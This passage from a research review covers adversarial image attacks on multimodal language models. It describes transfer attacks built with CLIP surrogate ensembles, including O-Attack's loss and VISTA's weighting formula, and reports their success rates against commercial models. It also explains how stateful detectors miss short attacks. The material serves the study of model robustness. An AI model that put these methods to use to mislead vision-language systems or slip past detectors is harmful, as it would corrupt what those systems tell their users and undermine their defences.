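A detector that acts on only two or three similar images will also flag harmless users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that these users also send similar images, such as successive stills from a security camera. Raising the threshold avoids these false alarms, but the detector then needs more similar images before it acts, and a short attack sends very few.

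The same paper also describes boundary detection, which flags accounts that submit an unusual number of images close to the victim's decision boundary, as image-space attacks often do. A weight search on one image produces only a few such queries. An account that attacked a thousand images would produce many more, and might stand out even if no single attack did.

### Models that answer in text

A multimodal large language model takes an image and a written question and replies in text. Researchers attack such models mainly by transfer, using open image encoders as surrogates and altering an image to bring its embeddings close to those of a target image, as described earlier. Many of these encoders are versions of CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings.

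With no fixed list of classes, researchers also need a new definition of success, and their definitions differ:

- *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) measures how often the model still classifies the image correctly.
- *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) has GPT-4 decide whether the model's caption still identifies the main object.
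- Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, use a targeted criterion. The victim captions the perturbed image and the target image, a language model rates the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as success.

The first two criteria are untargeted, so the attack only has to hide what the picture shows. Nie and colleagues instead want the model to describe a specific other picture.

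Their criterion is still fairly loose. The instructions tell the judge to score captions between 0.5 and 0.7 if they have the same subject but lack details, and to overlook small differences. In one example, the source image shows a motorboat and the target shows sheep in a field. Several models described sheep inside a red Yamaha vehicle, combining the two images. The success rate falls as the threshold rises, and for many models it approaches zero at the strictest settings.

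The loose criterion doesn't explain the high success rates, though. Under the same criterion, two older attacks succeeded on only 2.1% and 0.6% of images across ten commercial models, so the judge rarely counts an unrelated caption as a success. Nie and colleagues also asked six models questions about the perturbed images and scored the answers without comparing captions. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% on the original images to 16.1% on the perturbed ones.

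### How much the ensemble contributes

The method of Nie and colleagues, O-Attack, uses three CLIP models with equal weights. Earlier attacks mostly compare embeddings from an encoder's last layer. O-Attack compares features from several late layers, applies random dropout to the surrogates, and crops the images differently at each step. It also uses captions of the source and target images. Leaving out the caption terms, its loss is

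−μ + λσ²

Here μ is the mean similarity to the target image across the surrogates and crops, σ² is the variance of those similarities, and λ sets how strongly the attack penalises disagreement. Similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have the same mean as three similarities of 0.7, but a variance of 0.08 instead of zero. A perturbation that works moderately well on every surrogate therefore scores better than one that works very well on only two.

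The table gives average success rates on six commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16 levels. Nie and colleagues ran all the methods themselves.

| | Surrogates | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 3 | 39.7% |
| FOA-Attack | 3 | 46.2% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 | 69.2% |
| MPCAttack | 5 | 69.7% |
| O-Attack | 1 | 60.0% |
| O-Attack | 2 | 70.3% and 74.9% (two different pairs) |
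| O-Attack | 3 | 81.4% |
| O-Attack | 4 | 82.2% |

Going from one surrogate to three raised the success rate by 21 percentage points. Adding a fourth raised it by less than one more point, probably because the fourth has the same design as one of the first three and was only trained on different data. How an attack uses its surrogates matters at least as much as how many it has. With the same three CLIP models, O-Attack succeeded about twice as often as M-Attack, and with one CLIP model it still beat FOA-Attack with three.

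Success rates also depend on the victim model and the perturbation budget. Across ten commercial models, O-Attack averaged 77.1%. When Nie and colleagues halved the budget to 8 levels, the average on the original six fell from 81.4% to 47.7%. Among other widely used models, success ranged from 49.2% on Seed 2.0 to 95.5% on LLaVA 1.6, whose image encoder is a CLIP model. Longer reasoning did not reliably protect the victim. On GPT-5.5, the success rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

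Comparisons between methods also vary from paper to paper. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), which introduced MPCAttack, reports an average advantage of 5.35% over FOA-Attack in targeted attacks on closed models. Nie and colleagues measured the gap at more than 23 percentage points. The two papers used different images and victims, so one average is a poor guide to the advantage to expect elsewhere.

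Smaller experiments also show diminishing returns from additional surrogates. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) attacks AI agents that have to respect a price limit. Its success rate on GPT-4o was about 13% or 16% with one surrogate, 41% with two, 43% with three and 45% with four. In a preliminary test on separate image encoders, the attack succeeded on 82% of images with a CLIP encoder but on only 39% to 52% with three others. The attack therefore seems to exploit features specific to CLIP, and adding similar surrogates wouldn't correct that.

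Ordinary image classifiers make weaker surrogates for multimodal models. The 2025 paper on gradient-guided sampling used ResNet-50, Inception v3 and a vision transformer to attack five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models classified 79.2% of the original images correctly. An ordinary momentum attack on the ensemble reduced this to 74.7%, and the best of the earlier methods reduced it to 56.8%. The paper's own method lowered accuracy by a further 9% or more, but the models still classified nearly half the images correctly.

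O-Attack queries the victim models only to evaluate finished perturbations, so their outputs don't affect the image or the ensemble weights. Its results show how well an ensemble's perturbations can transfer, but not whether weight search would do better.

### Feedback from a multimodal victim

Weight search would be harder to run on these models. A classifier's scores show which of two failed perturbations came closer to success, but captions such as "a boat on a lake" and "a boat beside a dock" can't be ranked until someone chooses how to measure their distance from the target. The search would also need a lot of computation, since O-Attack takes about 245 seconds per image on an RTX 4090 graphics card, and preparing 50 perturbations for one image would take about 3.4 hours.

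Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, use a multimodal model's answers to set ensemble weights, though without searching over them. Their method, VISTA, covers parts of the image, asks the model about what remains, and records how much its answers change. This produces a map of the regions that most influence the model's description. Each surrogate i then gets a weight of

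w_i = a_i (1 + αρ_i)

The factor a_i is larger when the surrogate divides images into patches of about the same size as those in the map. ρ_i is the correlation between the map and the regions the surrogate attends to, with negative values set to zero. α controls how much this correlation affects the weight. If α is 1 and two surrogates have the same a_i but correlations of 0.5 and 0, their weights are in the ratio 1.5 to 1, which gives 0.6 and 0.4 after rescaling. VISTA also gives a bonus to surrogates whose type of training tends to produce good agreement with the map.

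VISTA uses the victim's responses to set the surrogate weights before it builds the perturbation. Unlike BASES, it never compares two sets of weights on the victim, so it can't detect when its formula has favoured the wrong surrogate.

A second version of VISTA gets the map from an open model and doesn't query the victim until the final test. On GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it had a success rate of up to 93%, compared with up to 97% for the version that queries the victim beforehand. These are each version's best results, so the average benefit of the earlier queries could be larger or smaller than four percentage points. The map also determines where in the image the perturbation is allowed to be strongest, so even an average difference wouldn't isolate the effect of the weights.
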